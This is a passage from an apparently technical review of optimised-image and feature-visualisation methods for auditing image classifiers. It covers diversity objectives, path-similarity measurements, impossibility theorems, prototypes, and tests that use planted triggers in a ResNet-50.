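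They then studied all 256 channels in a fairly early layer of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. The diversity term increased the minimum distance at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold, while the average activation stayed above 90%. Some units responded to a grid regardless of its lines' position or direction. Others responded to a shape only in a particular place, but its colour and size could vary. The largest ratios are partly due to the starting point, because if the images are nearly identical without the term, their minimum distance is close to zero and even a moderate difference is many times larger.

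The researchers repeated the analysis on a network with VGG-19's design but random weights, scaling its activations and distances to match VGG-19's at $\lambda = 0$. The random network's images varied much less at the same relative activation, so VGG-19's tolerance for variety comes from training rather than from its design alone. Images for early layers of ResNet-50 were less diverse on average than those for VGG-19.

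These results are for units that respond to small patches, so the same threshold may not suit a class logit. Six images can average 90% of the maximum if five are at 100% and one is at 40%, so an auditor should check each image separately.

The threshold can also exclude weak concepts. With the logit $3a + b$, the best image scores 3.16 and an image with only the second feature scores 1, or 32% of the maximum. If a score of 1 is enough for the classifier to predict the class, the second feature is sufficient, but no image in a batch held near 90% of the maximum will show it alone. The auditor could instead keep every image that the classifier assigns to the class, but this leaves more room for irrelevant content.

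### Variety across the whole batch

Even the minimum distance between images doesn't fully describe how diverse they are. The minimum distance is 1 both for four images at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and for four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1. The images in the square have a larger average distance but vary in only two independent ways instead of three.

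Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, measure the variety of the batch as a whole. They work on generators that draw pictures from text, not on audits, but the term could be used in either. They compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair,

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is a coarse summary of image $i$ and $\sigma$ is a typical distance between images. They then maximise $\log\det S$, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities, plus a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The determinant is zero if two images are identical and 1 if all are completely dissimilar.

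For two images with similarity $s$, the determinant of the similarity matrix is $1 - s^2$. Maximising its logarithm creates a pressure to reduce $s$ equal to $2s/(1 - s^2)$, which is about 100 at $s = 0.99$ and 1.3 at $s = 0.5$. This pushes near-copies apart strongly and different images only weakly, whereas a plain sum of similarities pushes equally hard on both.

Lee and colleagues write that a batch can keep every pairwise distance and still collapse into a few dimensions. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the distances determine the batch's shape, and the determinant they use is itself computed from those distances. But a batch can collapse while keeping a single summary of the distances, such as the minimum. With $\sigma = 1$, the determinant is only slightly higher for the more varied batch, at 0.172 for the tetrahedron and 0.160 for the square.

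In a test with points in a plane, 80% of the target points were in eight groups on an inner ring, and the rest were in eight groups on an outer ring. Ordinary guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more strictly, missed the outer ring. A method that compares pairs found the outer groups but only four of the inner ones. The determinant method found all 16. The number of groups in a real class isn't known, so an auditor couldn't check a batch this way.

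### Diverse edits of one photograph

An auditor who starts from a photograph can ask for several different changes to it. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, do this with a method called DiVE. It produces counterfactual images, which are images edited just enough to change the classifier's decision. DiVE first finds a code $z$ from which a generator can redraw the photograph. It then searches for several changes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ to this code by minimising

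$$\sum_i L_{\text{CF}}(\epsilon_i) + \lambda \sum_i L_{\text{prox}}(\epsilon_i) + \alpha\, L_{\text{div}}$$

The first term is small when the edited image gets the desired output. The second keeps the edit close to the original and penalises changing many numbers. The third discourages similar changes:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\epsilon_i \cdot \epsilon_j}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert\, \lVert \epsilon_j \rVert}\right)^2}$$

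Because the cosine is squared, two opposite changes count as the same. If one edit adds sunglasses and another removes them by reversing the change, the pair gets the full penalty.

Different edits can still be uninformative. Adding a smile predictably changes a smile classifier's output, and a generator may encode smiles in several numbers, so DiVE could return several edits that each add a smile in a different way. To prevent this, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate how strongly each number affects the classifier's output and which numbers interact. They sort the numbers into groups and allow each edit to change only one group.

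They tested this on a classifier that labels faces as young or not, and used a second network to check whether an edit had changed the person's apparent age. An edit counted as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but not the second network's. DiVE's edits were non-trivial 44% of the time, and 51% with the groups, compared with 5% for an earlier method called Progressive Exaggeration. Another earlier method reached 35% when the researchers gave it the same type of generator as DiVE's, so the diversity term accounts for at most part of the improvement. Each DiVE edit also changed nearly five facial attributes on average, so an auditor would still have to find out which of them mattered.

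In another experiment, they trained a smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men and all the others women. When DiVE edited faces until the classifier reported a smile, the apparent gender changed in 22% of cases, whereas the researchers estimated the classifier's bias at 75%. For edits from smile to no smile, the figures were 36% and 67%. For a classifier trained without this bias, DiVE changed the gender in 10% and 7% of cases. The edits therefore showed that the biased classifier relied on gender, but the rates of gender change greatly understated how much.

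### Recent methods for whole classes

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find concepts that the organisers had deliberately taught a network to link to a wrong class. Tagade and Rumbelow added a diversity objective to their prototypes, and another team tuned a generator to produce many candidates for such concepts.

Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features behind the stronger, natural features of the class, as the example with $3a + b$ would suggest. They replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, but their images still showed the problem. They concluded that the method probably needs larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight, which may make it hard to use on many classes.

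Other methods get variety from a generator. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for words to put in a text prompt so that Stable Diffusion generates images that the classifier assigns to the class with high probability. Their objective has one term for the classifier's response and one that helps the search settle on good words, but neither rewards variety among the images. An auditor can read the words, but if the prompt mentions one facet of the class, the generator is unlikely to draw another.

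Borycki and colleagues include a diversity term in their method for single channels. They generate two images per channel and penalise the cosine similarity between the two images' classifier features, averaged over all positions. They also let the encoding of the prompt vary randomly and learn how much it should vary.

When a generator makes the images, a lack of variety may have nothing to do with the classifier. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports experiments with Stable Diffusion and a version of FLUX in which stronger guidance made the images cluster around one typical image. If 20 optimised images all show a dumbbell in somebody's hand, the auditor should check whether weaker guidance produces other kinds of image.

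### The choice of distance

Nguyen and colleagues ask in their survey how different two images should be and how to measure that difference. The methods above handle this in different ways, and each fails to capture some differences between images.

| Method | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | which channels are active together | where in the picture they are active |
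| Cadena and colleagues | activations in the preceding layer | anything that layer does not encode |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | changes to the generator's code | whether a change adds or removes something |
| Borycki and colleagues | features averaged over positions | where in the picture they occur |
| Lee and colleagues | coarse summaries of the images | fine detail |

A diversity term that ignores position would not reward moving a hospital tag from one corner to another, even if the classifier responds to the tag in only one corner. One that ignores fine detail might miss the pattern on a dumbbell's handle.

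The scale of the activations also affects which differences between images count most. Suppose a layer encodes the colour of the dumbbell with values from 0 to 10 and the presence of an arm with values from 0 to 1. The distance between a red and a grey dumbbell can be 10, while adding an arm contributes at most 1. A batch of six images will mostly vary in colour, and all six may contain an arm. The set would look diverse to an auditor but would not show how the classifier responds to a dumbbell without an arm. Dividing each activation by its usual range would help in this case, but would also amplify activations that vary for unimportant reasons.

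### Content that appears only to be different

Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the images to differ can add unrelated things to them, such as eyes, and can create unnatural distinctions. For a unit that responds to balls, one might want separate images for footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but nothing in the search makes it divide them that way.

A diversity term makes an optimised image weaker evidence of which concepts the classifier relies on. In the earlier example, a concept with amount $c$ and no effect on the logit disappeared from the best image, but with a diversity term it can return. If the logit is $3a + b$ and $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 1$, the best image for a given $c$ scores $\sqrt{10(1 - c^2)}$, which is at least 90% of the maximum when $c$ is at most 0.44. When $c$ is 0.44, $b$ is only 0.28, so the irrelevant concept is more prominent than one the classifier uses. If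 the auditor accepts images at 32% of the maximum so that weak concepts can appear, $c$ can be as high as 0.95.

One way to check whether the classifier relies on a concept is to switch off the diversity term and continue the search from each image. If the logit is $\max(a, b)$, an image of an arm will stay an image of an arm, while an irrelevant concept should shrink. But if the logit is $3a + b$, an image dominated by the second feature will also drift back towards the single best image, even though that feature contributes to the logit. Removing the concept from the image and measuring how much the logit falls is more reliable.

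### Facets that no image shows

None of these methods guarantees that a batch covers every facet. The batch may have too few images to show each facet separately, and nobody knows in advance how many facets there are. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand and called finding the true number an open question.

A missing facet is also hard to interpret. Some training photographs of bell peppers show stuffed peppers, but searches that started from these photographs produced whole peppers. The classifier may give little weight to the stuffing. Alternatively, whole and stuffed peppers may share so many details that the starting image had too little influence, or whole peppers may be so common that the search reaches them from almost anywhere. In either of those cases, the classifier might still respond to stuffing.

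More runs reduce only part of this uncertainty. If an auditor runs 50 independent searches and none produces an arm without a dumbbell, the auditor can be 95% confident that such a search produces a lone arm less than about 6% of the time. This limits how often the search reaches that facet, but not how strongly the classifier responds to it. If almost every starting image leads to a dumbbell, or the prior rules out lone arms, all 50 searches may miss a concept that is sufficient for the class in ordinary photographs.

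## Whether the network treats synthetic images like photographs

An auditor who sees an arm in an optimised image of a dumbbell may predict that arms also raise the "dumbbell" score of photographs. This assumes that the network responds to the same features in synthetic and natural images, which may be false. For example, the network could contain a unit that raises the "dumbbell" score but responds only when skin fills most of the picture. An optimised image crowded with forearms would activate this unit strongly and raise the score, but a photograph with one arm might not activate it at all.

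In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes synthetic images like photographs by looking at its internal activations. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should excite some of the same intermediate units that lead to the "cat" logit. If the network processes an optimised image of a cat in the same way, that image should excite those units too.

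### Path similarity

Path similarity measures how alike two inputs' activations are at each layer. Geirhos and colleagues list the activations that each input produces at a layer and compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists. To do this, they replace each activation with its rank in its list and correlate the ranks. The result is 1 if the two lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For example, the activations (0, 2, 9, 4) and (1, 3, 50, 5) have a Spearman correlation of 1 because their ranks are the same.

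A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so they compare it with two baselines. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{syn}}$ the average between optimised images and photographs of the class they were made for. The normalised similarity is

$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

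A value of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another. A value of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is.

They applied this to Inception-V1, a convolutional network with 138 layers and sub-layers, using synthetic images made with Lucent. Comparing every pair of ImageNet's validation images would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used ten random classes, ten optimised images for each, and a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

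Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the normalised similarity was close to 0, meaning that the activations for an optimised image of a cat were about as similar to those for photographs of pizza or aeroplanes as to those for photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the earliest layers, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But the mismatch extended into layers that earlier research had described as responding to object parts. The rise in similarity near the final layers is also weak evidence of similar processing, because the search maximises a logit and the layers just before it must produce evidence for the class by some means.

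One possible explanation is that the optimised images are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and from NINCO, which has none of ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs.

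This shows that the network can process two unfamiliar photographs of the same thing in a similar way, but not that it processes an unfamiliar photograph like a familiar one, because both photographs in each pair came from ImageNet-V2. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class would have tested that more directly.

### What a low similarity means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images of this kind do not explain how networks process natural images. They recommend using the images to form but not confirm hypotheses, combining the images with photographs, and measuring the path similarity of every new method. They also found that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images unrelated to its behaviour on photographs while hardly changing that behaviour.

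The measurements are good evidence that most of the activations differ, but weaker evidence that the optimised images show the wrong concepts, because path similarity counts every activation equally, whether or not it affects the logit. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and only 20 of them influence the "dumbbell" logit. If an optimised image matches a photograph on those 20 units and is unrelated on the other 980, the correlation is only about 0.02. If instead the 20 are unrelated and the rest match, it is about 0.98.

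The measure also depends on where things are in the picture. The largest layer in the study has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). An arm on the left and the same arm on the right activate the same channels at different positions, so the correlation can be low. This also affects pairs of photographs, which is one reason two photographs of the same class may be only slightly more similar than two of different classes.

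When the baselines are this close, the normalised value exaggerates small differences. If photographs of the same class have a similarity of 0.50 and photographs of different classes 0.48, an optimised image at 0.46 has a normalised similarity of −1, and one at 0.52 has 2. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but they would have kept a layer with a difference of 0.02.

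### What the theorems rule out

Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that applies to any method based on finding the highest-scoring input. They ask whether a user who knows the highest-scoring image, the lowest-scoring image, and both scores can predict the score $f(x)$ of any other image. They consider three versions of the task: predicting the score exactly, predicting it within some margin, and saying whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

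The user can guess the midpoint between the two known scores and never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem is that no method can guarantee a smaller error for a general neural network. For any network and prediction method, there is another network with the same two images and scores for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The second theorem is that the user also can't reliably tell which end of the range a score is closer to.

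The proof uses simple functions. Suppose pictures vary only in how much of a forearm is visible, from 0 to 1, and the score also runs from 0 to 1. In one network, the score stays at 0 until half the forearm is visible, then rises steadily to 1. In another, it rises steadily to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Both networks give a full forearm the maximum score and no forearm the minimum, so the user sees the same two images for each. But when half the forearm is visible, the first network gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.

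Knowing more about the network helps only if the knowledge is very specific:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict the score? | Can the user tell which end it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or that it is a neural network | no | no |
| it is a network trained to minimise average error | no | no |
| it consists of linear pieces | no | no |
| it never falls, or never rises, as inputs increase | no | no |
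| it is convex (it curves only upwards) | no | no |
| it can't change faster than a known rate | no | only if the rate is low |
| it is linear with several inputs | no | no |
| it is linear with one input, or constant | yes | yes |

Here "linear" allows a constant to be added to the weighted sum. The entry for several inputs may seem surprising, since a linear function is so simple. Let $a$ be the amount of arm in a picture and $b$ the amount of snow, both between 0 and 1, and compare two scores:

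$$f_1 = 0.99a + 0.01(1-b), \qquad f_2 = 0.01a + 0.99(1-b)$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ are both highest for a picture with an arm and no snow, and lowest for one with snow and no arm. For a picture with an arm and snow, $f_1$ is 0.99 and $f_2$ is 0.01.

The difficulty comes from both the function and the limit on the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other constraints on the search could make linear functions predictable. The earlier example, with the logit $3a + b$ and the limit $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, is such a case. The best image was about $(0.95, 0.32)$, with a logit of 3.16, and the lowest possible logit is −3.16. If the user knows that the function is linear, multiplying the best image by its logit, 3.16, recovers the weights, 3 and 1. This method does not work for a deep network, because a deep network is not linear.

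Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simpler functions are easier to interpret in practice. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during a search. People in an earlier experiment had tended to interpret units more successfully when these changes were smaller in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36). But their success was almost uncorrelated with how far the whole search departed from a straight line (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

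The theorems set a hard limit on what an optimised image can guarantee, but they concern a more ambitious task than an audit. They cover the largest error over all possible inputs, including static, whereas an auditor cares about photographs. They also prove that a misleading network exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues describe that question as open, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. An auditor can also use the image to choose a test instead of predicting scores from it. In the forearm example, photographs with half a forearm would distinguish the two networks.

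Showing more images doesn't remove the limit, because two functions can give high scores to the same five or ten inputs and still differ on inputs close to them. Geirhos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the highest-scoring photographs in a dataset.

### Test sets and guarantees

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets offer no guarantee either, because two networks can give identical answers on a test set and still differ on some future input. They therefore regard optimised images as a complement to test scores.

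This is a good reply to anyone who rejects optimised images only because they lack a guarantee. But a test score can be used to estimate accuracy on other photographs from the same source, though not on photographs of a different kind. An optimised image cannot be used to make a similar estimate of how often the network will respond to its contents in photographs, because it is the most extreme input the search could find.

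### The activations of prototypes

Tagade and Rumbelow also measured path similarity for their own images. They generated prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes and collected 100 photographs of each class. They averaged the activations over the 100 photographs and compared each input with this mean, instead of comparing pairs of images. The table gives the average Spearman similarity over all layers.

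| Compared with the class mean | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

On average, prototypes were more similar to the mean than photographs of the class were. For ResNet-18, the prototypes' average similarity of 0.54 becomes $(0.54 - 0.41)/(0.50 - 0.41)$, or about 1.4, in the normalised form. Images made with Lucent were much less similar to the mean in the three examples shown. The similarity for "mosquito net" was 0.33 with Lucent and 0.61 for the prototype, for "Alaskan malamute" 0.22 and 0.53, and for "flute" 0.31 and 0.54. All three Lucent images scored below the average for photographs of other classes.

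The results also varied between layers. Tagade and Rumbelow require a prototype to be closer to the mean than the photographs are. They checked this with Spearman similarity and with L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between activations and so accounts for their size.

| Layers that met the criterion | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 55 of 67 (82%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |
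| Spearman similarity | 38 of 67 (57%) | 147 of 224 (66%) |

The paper also reports that prototypes had a higher Spearman similarity than photographs in all layers of ResNet-18, which seems to contradict the figure of 38 out of 67. Both could be true if the prototype was closer than every photograph in 38 layers and closer than the average photograph in all of them. The formal criterion does require the prototype to be closer than every photograph, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

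The gap between prototypes and photographs is small compared with the margins in the first table. Tagade and Rumbelow don't explain what these margins mean, but if they are standard deviations over the 11 classes and the two averages are treated as independent, the gap of 0.04 for ResNet-18 is only about 1.7 standard errors. The safer conclusion is that prototypes are about as similar to the class mean as photographs are. They are still clearly more similar to it than the Lucent images in the examples.

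### How independent of data the method is

Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their method's random transformations on 100 photographs of goldfish, although they call the method data-independent. They used Spearman similarity to the mean for this tuning, which therefore favoured the measure they later used to evaluate the method.

The evaluation is still a fair test of whether the settings work for other classes, because goldfish were not among the 11 classes. The results for InceptionV1 were also similar, although the tuning used only ResNet-18. However, both networks were trained on ImageNet, so an auditor with a classifier for knee X-rays would need some X-rays to check whether the same settings also give natural activations in that classifier.

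### The mean and the typical photograph

The comparison with the mean is a more serious problem, because an input can be closer to the mean than any photograph is and still not resemble any of them.

Suppose a layer has $d$ activations that vary independently across photographs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A photograph's squared distance from the mean is the sum of $d$ squared values that average 1, so a typical photograph lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. With 10,000 activations this distance is 100, and about 95% of photographs lie between 98.6 and 101.4. An input at the mean would be closer to it than any photograph but extremely atypical. An input at a distance of 80 would also meet Tagade and Rumbelow's criterion, yet be as far outside the normal range as one at 120.

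Real activations are not independent, but the mean can also be atypical when a class has several facets. Suppose half the photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit and half show a shopfront. One channel responds to fruit and another to shopfronts, so each photograph has activations of $(10, 0)$ or $(0, 10)$. The mean is $(5, 5)$, which no photograph has. A synthetic image with these activations has an L1 distance of 0 from the mean, while every photograph has a distance of 10.

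Comparing pairs of images, as Geirhos and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each photograph's activations correlate at 0.5 with the class mean and otherwise vary independently. Two photographs then correlate at about 0.25 with each other. An input whose activations equal the mean correlates at 0.5 with each photograph, so it is more similar to them than they are to one another. A normalised similarity above 1 can therefore mean that an image is unusually average rather than unusually natural.

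It makes sense for a prototype to be near the mean if, as Tagade and Rumbelow intend, it combines the representative features of a class. But if they want to show that the network treats prototypes like photographs, they should check that each prototype's distance from the mean falls within the range for photographs, rather than treat a smaller or larger distance as better. They could also compare each prototype with its most similar photographs, which would reveal any prototype that falls between two facets.

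### Newer methods and vision transformers

*Feature Accentuation* reports even higher path similarity by starting the search from a photograph $x_0$ and penalising changes to the activations $a_l$ in one layer:

$$\max_x\; f_c(T(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert a_l(T(x)) - a_l(T(x_0))\rVert$$

Here $T$ is the same random transformation for both images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using Pearson correlation between pairs, the study found that the resulting images, which it calls "supernatural", were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. A strong penalty gave very natural activations in early layers but less natural ones in later layers. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary optimised images. Some of the similarity comes directly from the starting photograph and the penalty. One would also expect a high average similarity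 from an image that exaggerates the common features of a class.

Görgün and colleagues report several measurements for vision transformers in *VITAL*, but not the path similarity of Geirhos and colleagues. Görgün's team first checked whether the network assigned each optimised image to the intended class.

| Network | Adjusting waves freely | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
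| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 90% |

Most images from the two older methods failed this test, even though both methods maximise the class logit. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the images misled the network.

They also used FID, which measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the mean and spread of their features. Lower values are better. For ViT-L-16, FID was 991 for adjusting waves freely, 947 for MACO and 126 for VITAL. Because FID includes the spread, it could in principle detect a set of images for one class that all lie too close to the mean. However, VITAL's search matches activations to those of photographs, so its low FID partly results from its objective, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge.

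They also mapped the activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 for five breeds of dog. Images made by freely adjusting their component waves all fell on one spot, away from every photograph. VITAL's images fell in the centre of the cluster of photographs for the right breed. Images from another method, DeepInversion, also fell in the right clusters, but the dogs in them were hard to recognise. So an image can have the right activations near the output without showing a person what the network responds to.

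*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an extreme example. It makes a small number of edits to a white image until a network's final summary of it closely matches the summary of a chosen photograph. People do not see the photograph in the result. Gradually blending the edited image into the photograph often made the similarity drop sharply before it recovered. If the edited image were just a faint version of the photograph, one would expect the similarity to increase along the way. These images match a summary instead of maximising a class logit, but they are still a reason not to rely on agreement in the last layers alone.

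*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) examines whether hidden layers represent pictures from trained generators differently from photographs. It builds on a method that labels individual units and then checks the labels. A label passes if at least 80% of web images of the concept activate the unit above a threshold and the unit responds significantly more strongly to them than to other images. An auditor could use units with such labels for a narrower test than path similarity. For example, if a unit reliably responds to arms in photographs, the auditor could check whether it also responds to what looks like an arm in an optimised image.

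### Similar processing and correct explanations

An optimised image can have perfect path similarity and still be an incorrect explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, but its optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the check because it produces natural activations, but it wouldn't reveal that the cow is irrelevant. The highest-scoring photographs in a dataset also pass, because they are photographs, but they don't separate the cow from the grass either.

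Starting from a photograph can also mislead an auditor about what the network detected in it. *Feature Accentuation* describes a photograph of an iguana that strongly lowers the "school bus" logit. Raising this logit changed the picture substantially, and a viewer might have concluded that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends masking the result with a heatmap of the parts of the original photograph that affected the logit.

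Conversely, an image may have to produce unusual activations to reveal a spurious correlation. If an arm alone is enough for the network to predict "dumbbell", the most informative image would show an arm and no dumbbell. Its activations would differ from those of the class's photographs, since nearly all of them contain a dumbbell. An auditor who discarded every image with a low path similarity might discard this one. *Feature Accentuation* describes the same conflict between staying close to natural images and finding spurious features.

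It would be more informative to compare only the activations that affect the logit. The logit is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, so the auditor can calculate which units contribute most to it in the optimised image. They can then edit the arm out of a photograph and measure how much each unit's contribution changes. If removing the arm reduces the contributions of the same units, the arm probably works in a similar way in both images. If the photograph's logit doesn't change, the network doesn't rely on the arm there, even if the optimised image produces natural activations.

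## Tests with a known answer: planted triggers

An optimised image can produce natural activations and still lead an auditor to name the wrong concept. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a network for which they know the right answer. They can make one by planting a trigger, which means training the network to link a concept to a wrong class. For example, a small smiley face might make it label any photograph "bullfrog". An auditor who has no pictures with the smiley is in the same position as the engineer whose test X-rays lack the hospital tag, except that researchers can check the auditor's answer.

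### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper and colleagues built such a test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 triggers of three kinds in a ResNet-50. A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into a photograph. A style trigger is a texture, such as elephant skin, in which an algorithm redraws the whole photograph. A natural-object trigger is an object that is part of the photographed scene. A trigger's success rate is the share of validation images with that trigger that the network assigns to the planted class.

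| Trigger | Kind | Works in | Planted class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | patch | any photograph | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | patch | any photograph | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | style | any photograph | vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | style | any photograph | ice cream | 100% |
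| Jellybeans | style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | style | ladles | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | natural object | any photograph | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | natural object | any photograph | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | natural object | any photograph | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | natural object | any photograph | spoonbill | 42.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which does not reveal that smileys or forks are triggers. Those images include none of the patches or redrawn photographs. The natural-object triggers are slightly easier to find. ImageNet has no "fork" class, but some of its photographs show forks, so an auditor might notice that pictures wrongly labelled "cicada" often contain one.

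### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools, which produce heatmaps, on images that already contained a planted patch. For 100 such images, they computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the heatmap and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did this for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same patches. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using the network.

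Most of the tools did little or no better than the edge detector. Five did modestly better on average, and only one, occlusion, did better consistently. Occlusion covers part of the photograph and records how much the output changes, so it is close to a direct test of what the classifier relies on. Casper and colleagues warn that it is known to work poorly for small features, large features and sets of features.

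The measure may score some of the tools too low. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a heatmap that marks only those is accurate, but the mask covers the whole 64-by-64-pixel square. A heatmap that marked only a tenth of the square would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the mask. *What Do You See?* (2020), an earlier test of seven explanation methods on 36 networks with planted triggers, measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger, a measure with the same weakness.

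### How the search methods differ

The main experiment compared nine ways of constructing images without examples of the trigger. Seven came from earlier research, and four of those seven are versions of the search described in the previous sections, which Casper and colleagues ran with Lucent. Two of the four maximise the logit of the planted class, and the other two maximise single units in the next-to-last layer. To choose those units, the researchers doubled each unit's activation on validation images and kept the ten that raised the planted class's logit most.

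They tried two image priors for both targets. The first is Lucent's usual method of adjusting waves. The second is a small pattern network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the search adjusts the network's weights.

An adversarial patch is a small picture that the search pastes into many different photographs at random positions. With $x \oplus T(\delta)$ for photograph $x$ with a randomly transformed copy of patch $\delta$ pasted in, the search looks for

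$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[\log P_c(x \oplus T(\delta))\big] - \lambda R(\delta)$$

where $R$ is the total variation. This is a direct search for something sufficient to change the prediction. Maximising the logit is less direct, because the best image for "bullfrog" may simply show a lot of frog. TABOR, a method from security research, also looks for a small addition that changes the prediction, and penalises large ones.

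Optimising a generator's latents has the same goal as the patch search but uses a different prior. The search adjusts the latents, which are the generator's internal activations, until the generator draws a patch that works. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such patches to find bugs in networks. The 2023 study added a version that tunes the generator's weights instead, so one search yields a generator that can draw many candidate patches rather than a single patch.

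The other new method, SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", ends with pieces of real photographs. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) also describes it. In the version that Casper and colleagues document in detail, it has five steps:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for the planted class with the generator's latents.
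2. Record the activations that each produces in the next-to-last layer, and do the same for 265,457 natural images.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the planted class is among the network's ten highest-scoring classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs.
5. Keep the ten that raise the probability of the planted class most.

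A person then looks for what the ten have in common. The method can find only concepts that are in the collection, and it can miss some of those. When Casper and colleagues added the four planted patches to the natural images, SNAFUE's ten results included the right patch in only two cases.

### How often people recognised the trigger

For each trigger and method, the researchers made 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the search's own objective. An auditor could select images the same way, since it doesn't require knowing the trigger. The researchers showed each method's images to a different group of 100 people and asked which of eight options each set of ten resembled. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

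This table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

| Images from | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner units, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Class logit, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner units, pattern network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Class logit, pattern network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
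| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator's latents | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two searches for the class logit have the same goal but use different image priors. One was no better than guessing and the other reached 37%, which is good evidence that the prior can determine whether an audit succeeds. With the pattern network, images for the class logit were more useful than images for inner units. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually works through many units, and that single units also respond to things unrelated to it.

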